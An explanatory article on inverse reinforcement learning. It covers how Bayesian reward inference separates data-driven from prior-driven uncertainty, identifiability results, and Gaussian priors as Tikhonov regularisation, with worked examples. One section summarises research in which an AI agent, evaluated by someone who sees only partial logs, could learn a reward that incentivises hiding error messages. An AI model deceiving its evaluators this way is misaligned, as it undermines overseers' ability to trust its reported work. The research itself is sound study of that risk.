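# Separating data-driven and prior-driven uncertainty in inferred reward functions

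## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The answer is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, or to each outcome. IRL assumes that the agent is trying to maximise the total of these numbers. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications including teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert's manoeuvres, predicting taxi routes and anticipating pedestrians' movements.

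The same behaviour usually fits many reward functions, so Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of one best guess. The spread of that distribution measures uncertainty. Some of the spread comes from having few or noisy observations, and some comes from the analyst's prior assumptions about the reward, on which the observations had little or no bearing. The final distribution doesn't show how much comes from each source. Methods for separating them come mostly from econometrics and the theory of inverse problems (recovering hidden quantities from indirect measurements), and few people have explicitly applied them to rewards.

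### Decision processes and the value of an action

IRL usually models the agent and its environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent acts step by step and the environment responds. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of each starting state, and a reward for taking an action in a state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state.

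Arora and Doshi illustrate this with a driver on a congested freeway where another car is trying to merge. The state would cover the cars' positions and speeds, and the actions include braking and gentle acceleration. A designer might write a reward of +1 for any action near the junction that reduces the difference between the two cars' speeds and −1 for any that increases it. That reward leaves out the safe distance between the cars, so the designer would have to tune it.

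Most actions matter for what follows as well as for what they yield at once. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward t steps away has weight γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps ahead is worth 8.1 now. The sum of all these discounted rewards is the return. The optimal action value, Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

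Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q* follows an optimal policy.

Q* links an agent's reward to the behaviour an observer sees. Suppose an action brings a penalty of 1 now and leads for certain to a reward of 10 at the next step, after which the process ends. With γ = 0.9, its Q* is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. An observer who sees a person take this action should not conclude that the person enjoys the penalty.

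### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward from an agent's behavior. In Arora and Doshi's formal statement, the observer knows the whole decision process except the reward, and must find the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from an agent called the expert.

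Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced the problem under this name in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell saw it as a way to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are difficult to specify by hand. Russell also argued that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. A slight change in how the environment responds can make a learned policy useless, while the goals behind it stay the same. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that control theorists had been studying essentially the same problem, under the name of inverse optimal control, since Kalman's work of 1964.

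Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), published two years after Russell's paper, characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Ng and Russell used this result to derive three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the entire policy and one for the more realistic case of an observer who has only a finite set of trajectories. In all three, they had to deal with what they called degeneracy, the large number of reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour.

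Inferring rewards is also useful in practice, because writing a reward function by hand is hard even for small tasks. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to insert a peg using camera images. People who would struggle to write down a reward for walking or driving can easily demonstrate either one.

### A model of imperfect choice

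People make mistakes. An observer who assumed perfect choice would have to throw out the correct reward function after a single slip, so most methods assume that better options are only more probable. The standard version is the Boltzmann model, which also goes by the names softmax and logit:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / [ sum over all actions a′ of exp(β Q*(s, a′)) ].

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally probable, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1.

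With two options, the formula reduces to the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, applied to β times the difference between their values. If one option is better by 1, a person with β = 1 picks it about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it about 99% of the time. The same curve is commonly used to train language models, where a "reward model" scores two answers to the same prompt. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes it by its older name, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer is the sigmoid of that answer's score minus the other's.

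*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a general form of the model in which an option can be a distribution over outcomes, valued by its expected reward. An even lottery over two outcomes therefore has a value equal to the average of their rewards. The paper also offers a justification for the exponential form. Among all the ways of choosing whose average reward is within a fixed distance of the best, the Boltzmann model has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds the least further structure. Whether people choose this way is an empirical question.

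### Prior, likelihood and posterior

For any reward function, the choice model gives the probability of the behaviour on record. The likelihood is that same probability with the behaviour held fixed and the reward allowed to vary. Bayesian IRL combines it with a prior, p(r), a distribution over reward functions that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over rewards once the data D are in:

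p(r | D) = p(D | r) × p(r) / p(D).

The denominator p(D) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two candidate reward functions. Under the first, A is worth 1 more than B, and under the second, B is worth 1 more than A. The prior gives each a probability of 0.50. A person with β = 1 picks A, which has a likelihood of 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second. The posterior probability of the first candidate therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If the person picks A again, it rises to 0.88.

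Under Bayes' rule, a reward function with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the person does. If two reward functions make the recorded behaviour equally probable, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior, however long the record is.

Ramachandran and Amir first treated inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as Bayesian inference in 2007. Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a posterior to a single estimate. Several rewards would explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, and having only limited demonstrations in practice adds further uncertainty. They want the posterior so they can find policies that perform well under all the rewards that remain plausible, and decide which demonstration to request next. The posterior has a known closed form in only a few special cases, so the methods otherwise rely on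 sampling or approximation.

### Uncertainty has directions

Describing the uncertainty about several unknown rewards takes more than one number. A covariance matrix, Σ, arranges these numbers in a table, which has three rows and three columns when there are three outcomes. The diagonal holds the variance of each reward, which is the average squared distance of the reward from its mean. Each other entry holds the covariance of a pair of rewards, which is positive when the two tend to be high or low together.

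The off-diagonal entries are easy to neglect, but they matter a lot. Suppose the rewards of A and B each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. The variance of their sum is 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8, while the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. The observer knows little about how good either outcome is but a good deal about which is better, and the diagonal entries alone don't show this.

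A direction in reward space is a list of weights, one for each outcome. The weights (1, −1, 0) give the difference between the rewards of A and B, and (1, 1, 1) gives the sum of all three rewards. For any list of weights w, the variance of the weighted sum is wᵀΣw, which is the sum of the entries of the covariance matrix Σ, each multiplied by the weights for its row and column. The matrix therefore determines the uncertainty along every direction, including directions that match no single outcome. Bajgar and colleagues model covariances explicitly for a related reason. Adding the same constant to the Q-values of every action in a state leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged, so uncertainty about those values tends to be shared between actions.

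### Three outcomes and ten reports

In a small example, there are three outcomes, A, B and C, with unknown rewards r(A), r(B) and r(C). The person makes one decision at a time, and each decision has no later consequences, so the value of an outcome is its reward. Each reward has an independent normal (Gaussian) prior with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), which puts about 95% of the probability between −2 and 2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) also used a Gaussian prior, placed jointly on the rewards of all states, and a recent review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), sets up Bayesian IRL with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise.

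The person does not choose between the outcomes. They report how much better one is than the other, and each report contains an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 1. Nine of the reports compare A with B:

report = r(A) − r(B) + error.

One report compares an even lottery over A and B with the outcome C:

report = ½ r(A) + ½ r(B) − r(C) + error.

Researchers have collected reports of this kind and found them useful. In experiments for *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one robot trajectory to another, and this gave significantly better reward estimates than plain choices did. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) has a comparable result for language models, where feedback on the strength of preferences led to models with better ratings. The example assumes normal error because this makes every later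 calculation exact, which the Boltzmann model would not. The assumption may not hold in practice, since the estimated noise in the slider study was so high that the researchers doubted their own Gaussian model of it.

All ten reports can be written as one equation, y = Gr + error, where y is the list of reports, r is the list of three rewards and G has ten rows of weights. Nine of the rows are (1, −1, 0) and one is (½, ½, −1). Every row adds up to zero, so raising all three rewards by 5 would not change any report. The data therefore contain no information about the overall level of the rewards.

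| Combination of rewards | Weights on A, B, C | Reports about it | Prior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1, −1, 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Average of A and B, minus C | ½, ½, −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average of all three | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |

The prior variances in the last column differ only because the squared weights add up to different totals. Scaling each combination so that its squared weights add up to 1 gives it a prior variance of 1. The prior is the same in every direction, so any difference between directions in the posterior must come from the reports. The three directions are also at right angles to one another, so under this prior a report about one carries no information about the other two.

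After the ten reports, the posterior still has some width along all three directions. How much of the remaining uncertainty comes from noisy or scarce data, and how much from the prior?

The source of the uncertainty determines whether more data of the same kind would help. With ninety comparisons of A and B instead of nine, the errors would largely average out and the uncertainty about the difference in reward between A and B would shrink towards zero. No number of such comparisons would reduce the uncertainty about the overall level of reward, which comes from the prior. An analyst who started with a tenth of the prior variance would report a tenth of the variance for that level without having learned anything more about the person. This dependence on the prior is harmless if the only decision is which of A, B and C to provide, but not if providing none of them is also an option, because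 the level then determines whether any of them is worth having. A system that requests more comparisons whenever its posterior is wide would keep requesting them forever.

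## Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Reports comparing A, B and C could not have revealed the overall level of the three rewards, however many there were. When decisions have later consequences, behaviour leaves many more features of the reward undetermined. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and a small change in the data changes it only slightly. A problem that fails any of them is ill-posed, and IRL can fail all three.

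The lack of a unique solution is the most serious failure, because it would remain even if the observer knew the agent's policy exactly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates the statistical task of estimating the policy from the inverse problem of inferring the reward from that policy.

### Agents that never make mistakes

Suppose an agent always acts optimally and the observer knows what it does in every state. Even then, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

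Many less trivial reward functions fit too, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, described all of them. In slightly simplified form, a reward function fits if and only if there is a function v of the state such that

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] − c(s, a),

where c(s, a) is zero for every action the agent takes and zero or more for every other action. Here v(s) is the optimal value of state s, and c(s, a) is the return the agent would lose by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time. In that case c must be positive for all the actions it avoids, which rules out the zero reward unless the agent avoids nothing.

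Multiplying a reward function that fits by any positive number gives another that fits, and so does adding two of them together, so the reward functions that fit form a convex cone. If each of the |S| states has a single best action out of |A|, v supplies |S| free numbers and c supplies another |S|(|A| − 1). The cone therefore has |S||A| dimensions, as many as there are unknown rewards, and even perfect behaviour yields only inequalities. For example, a person who always picks one option over another likes it better, but the difference in reward could be 0.01 or 100.

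### Agents that sometimes make mistakes

An observer can infer how much better one option is from how often a person mistakenly picks the other. For example, if a person with β = 1 picks A over B 73% of the time, A is better by 1. But the theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that even an observer who knows all the choice probabilities cannot work out the whole reward function.

Cao and colleagues analyse an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises its return plus a bonus for varying its actions. The bonus at each step is 1/β times the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. The best policy for this agent is again a softmax:

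π(a|s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)]),

where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] and V(s) = (1/β) log [ sum over all actions a of exp(β Q(s, a)) ].

V(s) is a smooth approximation of the highest Q-value in the state. A Boltzmann agent values the future as if it will act optimally from then on, while an entropy-regularised agent accounts for the randomness in its later actions.

The logarithm of the first equation gives Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s). Substituting this into the formula for Q and rearranging gives r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)], so every reward function that leads to the policy π has this form. Cao and colleagues also proved the converse. For any function v of the state whatsoever, the reward function

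r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

leads to exactly the policy π, and v is its value function.

We can check this by using v as the value function in the formula for Q, which gives Q-values of (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1, the smooth maximum of these Q-values is v(s), so v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. No other function satisfies it, because the largest gap between two solutions is at most γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1, that gap must be zero.

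Potential shaping adds v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] to a reward function. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. Each step subtracts γv(s′) and the next step adds the same amount back, so over a whole trajectory only the value of v at the starting state is left, and the agent can't influence that.

For example, suppose a person can be in one of two places, X or Y, and at each step can stay or move to the other. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table shows the person's behaviour and two of the reward functions that fit it.

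| | Stay in X | Move from X to Y | Stay in Y | Move from Y to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in that place | 27% | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Reward with v(X) = 0 and v(Y) = 0 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| Reward with v(X) = 0 and v(Y) = 10 | −1.31 | −9.31 | 0.69 | 8.69 |

With v = 0 everywhere, the person moves to Y because moving is better in itself than staying. With v(Y) = 10, the move is very unpleasant, but the person puts up with it for what comes later. However long we watched this person, we could not tell which is true. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods, a popular family of IRL algorithms, in effect treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the person ignores the future.

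There are |S||A| unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one value of v for each state. In a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, unlimited observation would determine 300 independent combinations of the 400 rewards and leave 100 undetermined. With a single state and the three options A, B and C, the one undetermined number is the overall level of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that the choices of an ordinary Boltzmann agent leave exactly the same changes to the reward undetermined.

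### When no reward function fits

The theorem guarantees a solution for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, as long as the reward can depend on both the state and the action. Several IRL methods assume that the reward depends on the state alone, which removes much of the ambiguity but means that there may be no solution.

In the example, a reward that depends only on the place must be the same for staying in X as for moving out of it. The formula then requires v(Y) − v(X) = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The choices in Y require the same difference, so a solution exists, with the reward of Y 1.11 higher than that of X. Now suppose that the person stays in Y 88% of the time instead of 73%. The choices in X still require a difference of 1.11, but the choices in Y require 2.22, so no reward that depends only on the place can fit. Cao and colleagues show that, in general, a state-only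 reward must satisfy |S||A| equations with only |S| unknowns. When no such reward fits, the observer at least learns that the reward doesn't depend only on the state. They suggest then using the v that comes closest to satisfying the equations.

### Several agents with the same reward

The ambiguity arises because choices depend on the sum of immediate reward and future value. An observer can sometimes separate the two by watching a second agent who has the same reward function but a different discount factor or a different environment. Cao and colleagues write the reward formula once for each agent and set the two equal:

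(1/β) log [π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s)] = v₂(s) − v₁(s) + γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)].

The left side is known, so there are |S||A| equations, one for each state and action, in 2|S| unknown values. If the two situations differ enough, the rewards are determined except for a constant added to all of them, which never affects behaviour. The precise condition is that, when the left side is set to zero, v₁ or v₂ is constant in every solution. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of situations "value-distinguishing".

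The two-place example meets this condition. Suppose a second person has the same rewards but ignores the future, so that γ₂ = 0. With the first reward function in the table, this person would still move from X to Y 73% of the time. With the second, the reward would be −9.31 for moving and −1.31 for staying, so they would move about 0.03% of the time.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a test a computer can run. For each action, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ hold the two agents' transition probabilities for that action and I is the identity matrix. It then stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where rank is the number of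 linearly independent rows. With three agents, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1.

If the agents share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the test is simpler. Each other action's transition matrix is subtracted from the first action's, and the matrix formed by stacking these differences must have rank |S| − 1. This means different actions have to lead to sufficiently different places.

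It also helps to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The test matrix then gains d columns, and the required rank becomes 2|S| + d − 1. If no combination of the features is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d lets the observer recover the reward exactly, including its level.

Some features of the reward cannot be identified from behaviour, however many agents are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, which changes over time independently of the agent's actions and everything else in the environment. For example, a person might enjoy sunny days much more than rainy ones, but since no action affects the weather, this preference never influences their choices.

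These tests assume that the agents have exactly the same reward function, which is a strong assumption for different people. They are also sensitive to numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank, and they give a separate condition for estimated probabilities. Cao and colleagues similarly note that the equations for v can have a unique solution that is still very sensitive to errors in the estimated policies.

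A deadline can make it unnecessary to observe a second agent. One step before the end, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward and the final payoff, while earlier choices also depend on the rewards in between. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows the final payoff, behaviour at different distances from the deadline can determine the reward up to a constant. This requires that the agent can reach every state and that its possible action sequences produce enough different patterns of time spent in each state.

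If the reward may change from step to step, the ambiguity returns at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by preferring simple explanations. One of their methods finds the reward function that changes the fewest times. It works backwards from the end, finds the longest stretch that a single reward can explain, and then starts a new stretch, which gives an exact solution in polynomial time. Their other method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible. This requires minimising the rank of a matrix, which they do approximately. Both methods choose among reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well, so the answer is right only if the person's rewards are that simple.

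### What other kinds of feedback leave open

Skalse and colleagues ask the same question about several kinds of data. They treat each kind as a function that maps a reward function to what the observer would see with unlimited data. If two reward functions give the same output, they cannot be told apart from that data.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
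|---|---|
| Choices of a perfectly optimal agent | Potential shaping, and any change in how bad the avoided actions are |
| Choices of a Boltzmann or entropy-regularised agent | Potential shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same v in every starting state, and changes to steps that no trajectory can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | Changes to steps that can never happen |
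| Error-free rankings of lotteries over whole trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, and multiplication by a positive number |

If the reward may also depend on the next state, an agent's choices reveal only its average over the possible next states.

Comparisons of fragments determine the reward best because they can include one between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. The odds of choosing the step then give its reward directly. Asking people to make this comparison seems unrealistic, so the result is more of an upper limit than a practical method.

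Noisy comparisons contain more information about the reward than error-free ones. Under the Boltzmann model, the frequency of mistakes depends on the difference in return, so it shows how much better one trajectory is than another, while a perfect ranking shows only their order. This advantage depends on the noise having the assumed form. The observer must also know β, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities.

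Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each can rule out reward functions that the other cannot. In a single fixed environment, most kinds of data leave much the same ambiguity, so Skalse and colleagues expect observing several environments to reduce it more.

Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues find that most of these kinds of data are enough to identify an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons of trajectories are an exception, because in an environment with chance outcomes the order alone doesn't determine which gambles are worth taking. The guarantee can fail badly in a new environment, and it also depends on how people discount the future. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a discount rate that falls as the delay grows,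 rather than by a constant factor γ per step. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* shows that IRL generally cannot identify even the correct optimal policy for such agents.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who compare pieces of an AI system's work often don't see everything the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an evaluator who sees some observations, forms a belief about which trajectory produced them, and compares expected returns under that belief. Even if the observer inferring the reward knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, the comparisons can leave part of the reward undetermined.

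In one example, a software agent installs a program and can add a command that hides error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without the command. The evaluator sees only the log, so their comparisons determine only the average reward of the two cases, weighted by how probable the evaluator thinks each one is. If the cases seem equally probable, a reward of 5 for each fits the feedback as well as 105 with the command and −95 without it. A system that learned the second pair would have an incentive to hide errors.

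Lang and colleagues describe the ambiguity with two matrices. B maps the true return of each trajectory to the evaluator's expected return for each set of observations. Its kernel, ker B, contains the changes in return that average to zero under every belief, so they don't affect the evaluator's choices. Γ maps a reward for each state to a return for each trajectory, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some reward function can produce. The feedback therefore determines the return function only up to adding a constant and any element of the overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ.

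The overlap sometimes contains only zero. In another installation example, the beliefs leave one combination of returns undetermined, but no assignment of rewards to states could produce it, so the feedback determines the returns. When this happens, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

Under the usual technical assumptions, potential shaping changes every return by the same constant, so it does not change which policy is best. The ambiguity from partial observation can, because information about what the person wants is missing. Lang and colleagues tested a learning method that accounts for the evaluator's limited view in four simulated cases. It found the optimal policy in three of them, while a method that ignored the limitation found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because under their theory some ambiguity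 remained in that case.

### Rare actions

So far the observer has known the policy exactly. With a finite record, the observer has to estimate it, and the term log π(a|s) makes the estimated reward unstable for rare actions. Suppose that β = 1 and the observer has seen a person make 1,000 decisions in the same state. If the observer had seen an action twice instead of once, its estimated reward relative to the common actions would be higher by log 2, or about 0.69. For an action seen 501 times instead of 500, the increase would be only about 0.002.

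An action with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 decisions. The observed frequency is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite reward function fits the record. The problem gets worse as people get better at choosing, because they take bad options less often and so leave less evidence of how bad those options are.

### How quickly estimates improve

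Any result about the speed of learning must specify which of the many possible reward functions the observer is estimating. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the unique function v that minimises the average squared reward, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it. They first estimate the policy by penalised maximum likelihood and then compute this least-squares reward from it.

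The analysis assumes that the starting point's influence on the expert's later states and actions fades at a steady rate, and that every candidate policy gives each action at least some minimum probability. If the candidate policies have a fixed number of parameters and include the expert's own policy, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of observed steps.

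Learning is much slower under weaker assumptions. If the observer knows only that the Q-values vary smoothly, with smoothness k, over a state space with d dimensions, the squared error falls as N to the power −2k/(2k + d), again up to logarithmic factors. With k = 2 and d = 10, halving the squared error takes about 11 times as much data. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same power of N, which applies even to an observer who knows v.

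The bounds depend on the minimum action probability only through its logarithm, because the error they limit is an average that weights each action by its probability. After n visits to a state, the squared error in the log probability of a rare action with probability p is roughly 1/(np). Multiplying by the weight p leaves roughly 1/n, however rare the action is. The average error can therefore be small while the reward of a rarely chosen action remains almost unknown, and that action may be the one an observer needs to know about. The bounds also concern the least-squares reward, which may be far from the person's true reward.

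*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features, for entropy-regularised agents that act for a fixed number of steps. It shows that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of independent demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL mostly gave rates of 1/√n for a related measure of error. The analysis doesn't require the expert to visit every state, but it needs bounded features and enough demonstrations. When the environment is deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

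The 1/n bound weights squared errors by the curvature of the loss function. Curvature is high along a direction in reward space if a small change in that direction clearly worsens the fit. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, a squared error of 100 counts as 1, so the bound allows large errors where the data contain little information. If the curvature is zero, changing the reward in that direction does not change the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these flat directions are the same whatever the true weights are, and their main result assumes that there are none.

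### Three different failures

Behaviour never identifies the features of a reward that have zero curvature, such as the v of a single agent or a liking for sunny weather. Only a different kind of data or an assumption about the reward can reduce the uncertainty about them.

Low but positive curvature means that the data identify a feature but constrain it only weakly, as with the reward of an action that a person takes once in a thousand decisions. More data helps here, although the amount needed may be impractical. In a small sample, low and zero curvature can look alike because both leave a wide range of values that fit. The observer can tell them apart by working out from the model which directions have zero curvature.

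A wrong choice model causes a different kind of error. *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse's thesis, treats it as a separate difficulty from ambiguity, because the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. Suppose that A is better than B by 1 and that a person with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 will conclude that A is better by 2, and will become more certain of this as the record grows.

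## How a Gaussian prior acts as regularisation

An observer can choose one of the many reward functions that fit the data by using regularisation, which adds a penalty to the measure of fit so that an ill-posed problem has one stable solution. In the best-known version, Tikhonov regularisation, the penalty grows with the squared size of the solution. Statisticians call this ridge regression when the model is linear. A Gaussian prior leads to the same calculation.

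### From prior to penalty

Take the linear model y = Gr + error, with independent normal errors of variance σ². Let the prior on the rewards be N(m, Σ₀), where m lists the prior means and Σ₀ is the prior covariance matrix. The likelihood is then proportional to

exp( −|y − Gr|² / 2σ² ),

where |·|² means the sum of squares, and the prior is proportional to

exp( −½ (r − m)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (r − m) ).

Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which adds the exponents. The posterior density is therefore highest where

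J(r) = |y − Gr|² / 2σ² + ½ (r − m)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (r − m)

is lowest. The reward function at that point is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The first term of J measures how badly r fits the reports. The second is a Tikhonov penalty for straying from the prior mean, and its matrix, Σ₀⁻¹, is the prior precision. Setting the gradient of J to zero gives

(GᵀG/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹) r = Gᵀy/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹m.

The lecture notes *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* (2018) derive this equation and point out that the posterior is Gaussian here, so its peak is also its mean. *The Bayesian Approach To Inverse Problems* (2013) shows that the equivalence extends to Gaussian priors over functions.

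If the rewards have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance τ², multiplying J by 2σ² gives |y − Gr|² + (σ²/τ²)|r|², the ridge regression objective. The penalty is heavy when the reports are noisy or the prior is narrow.

### The estimate for three outcomes

In the example with outcomes A, B and C, each reward has an independent N(0, 1) prior and each report has error variance 1. Suppose that the nine comparisons of A with B average 2, and that the one report comparing the lottery with C is 1. Write d for r(A) − r(B), h for the average of r(A) and r(B) minus r(C), and L for the average of all three rewards. Then

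2J = 9(2 − d)² + (1 − h)² + d²/2 + h²/1.5 + 3L² + constant,

where the constant is the scatter of the nine reports around their average. No term contains more than one of the three unknowns, so each can be minimised separately.

The minimum for d is where 9(2 − d) = d/2, which gives d = 1.895. The minimum for h is where 1 − h = h/1.5, which gives h = 0.6. L appears only in the penalty, so its estimate is the prior mean, 0. Converting these values back gives estimated rewards of about 1.15 for A, −0.75 for B and −0.40 for C.

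Both differences have shrunk from what the reports alone suggest, but by different amounts. The amount depends on the information ratio λ, which is the information that the data carry along a direction divided by the prior precision along it. Here λ equals the number of reports times the prior variance, divided by the error variance. The estimate is

λ/(1 + λ) × (value from the data) + 1/(1 + λ) × (prior mean).

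| Combination of rewards | Value from the reports | λ | λ/(1 + λ) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 2 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 0.947 | 1.895 |
| Average of A and B, minus C | 1 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average of all three | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any other G and Σ₀, the same formula holds along the eigenvectors of Σ₀^½ GᵀG Σ₀^½ / σ², whose eigenvalues are the information ratios.

If the prior mean of every reward moves from 0 to 5, each estimate also rises by 5, giving 6.15, 4.25 and 4.60. The fit to the ten reports does not change.

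Correlations in the prior also change the penalty. If the analyst believed that A and B were similar and set their prior covariance to 0.9, the prior variance of their difference would be 0.2 instead of 2. With the same reports, the ratio λ would fall from 18 to 1.8, and the estimated difference would fall from 1.895 to 1.29.

### What the penalty repairs

A Gaussian prior with positive variance in every direction restores all three of Hadamard's conditions: existence, uniqueness and stability.

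The misfit term doesn't change when the three rewards rise by the same amount, but the penalty curves upwards in every direction, so J has a single lowest point. It would not have one if the penalty were also flat in that direction. Bakeer, Herbers and Marx (2025), in *Sensor Informativeness, Identifiability, and Uncertainty in Bayesian Inverse Problems*, estimate the stiffness of a bridge along its length from tilt measurements, and they penalise differences between neighbouring segments. This works because their measurements depend on the actual stiffness, not just on differences between segments. The same penalty on the differences between A, B and C would leave the overall level of the rewards undetermined.

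The priors make the estimate more stable by making it depend less on the report. Suppose the only report compares A with a lottery that gives A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. The difference in value is 0.01 × (r(A) − r(B)). Without a prior, the observer would estimate r(A) − r(B) by multiplying the report by 100, so an error of 1 in the report would shift the estimate by 100. With the N(0, 1) priors, the same error would shift it by only about 0.02.

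When a person never picks one of the options, no finite reward fits best, because a larger difference in reward always improves the fit. A Gaussian prior makes the estimate finite, since the penalty eventually grows faster than the fit improves, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. If the person picks A over B in all of 1,000 decisions, with β = 1 and the N(0, 1) priors, the MAP estimate of the difference is about 5.8. If each prior variance were 10, it would be about 7.8.

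### What it cannot repair

The penalty also gives an estimate along unidentified directions, but the data provide no evidence that this estimate is correct. *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* proves this for the linear-Gaussian case with fewer independent measurements than unknowns. As the noise shrinks to zero, the prior stops influencing the combinations of unknowns that the measurements determine but still influences the rest, so the posterior doesn't converge to the true values.

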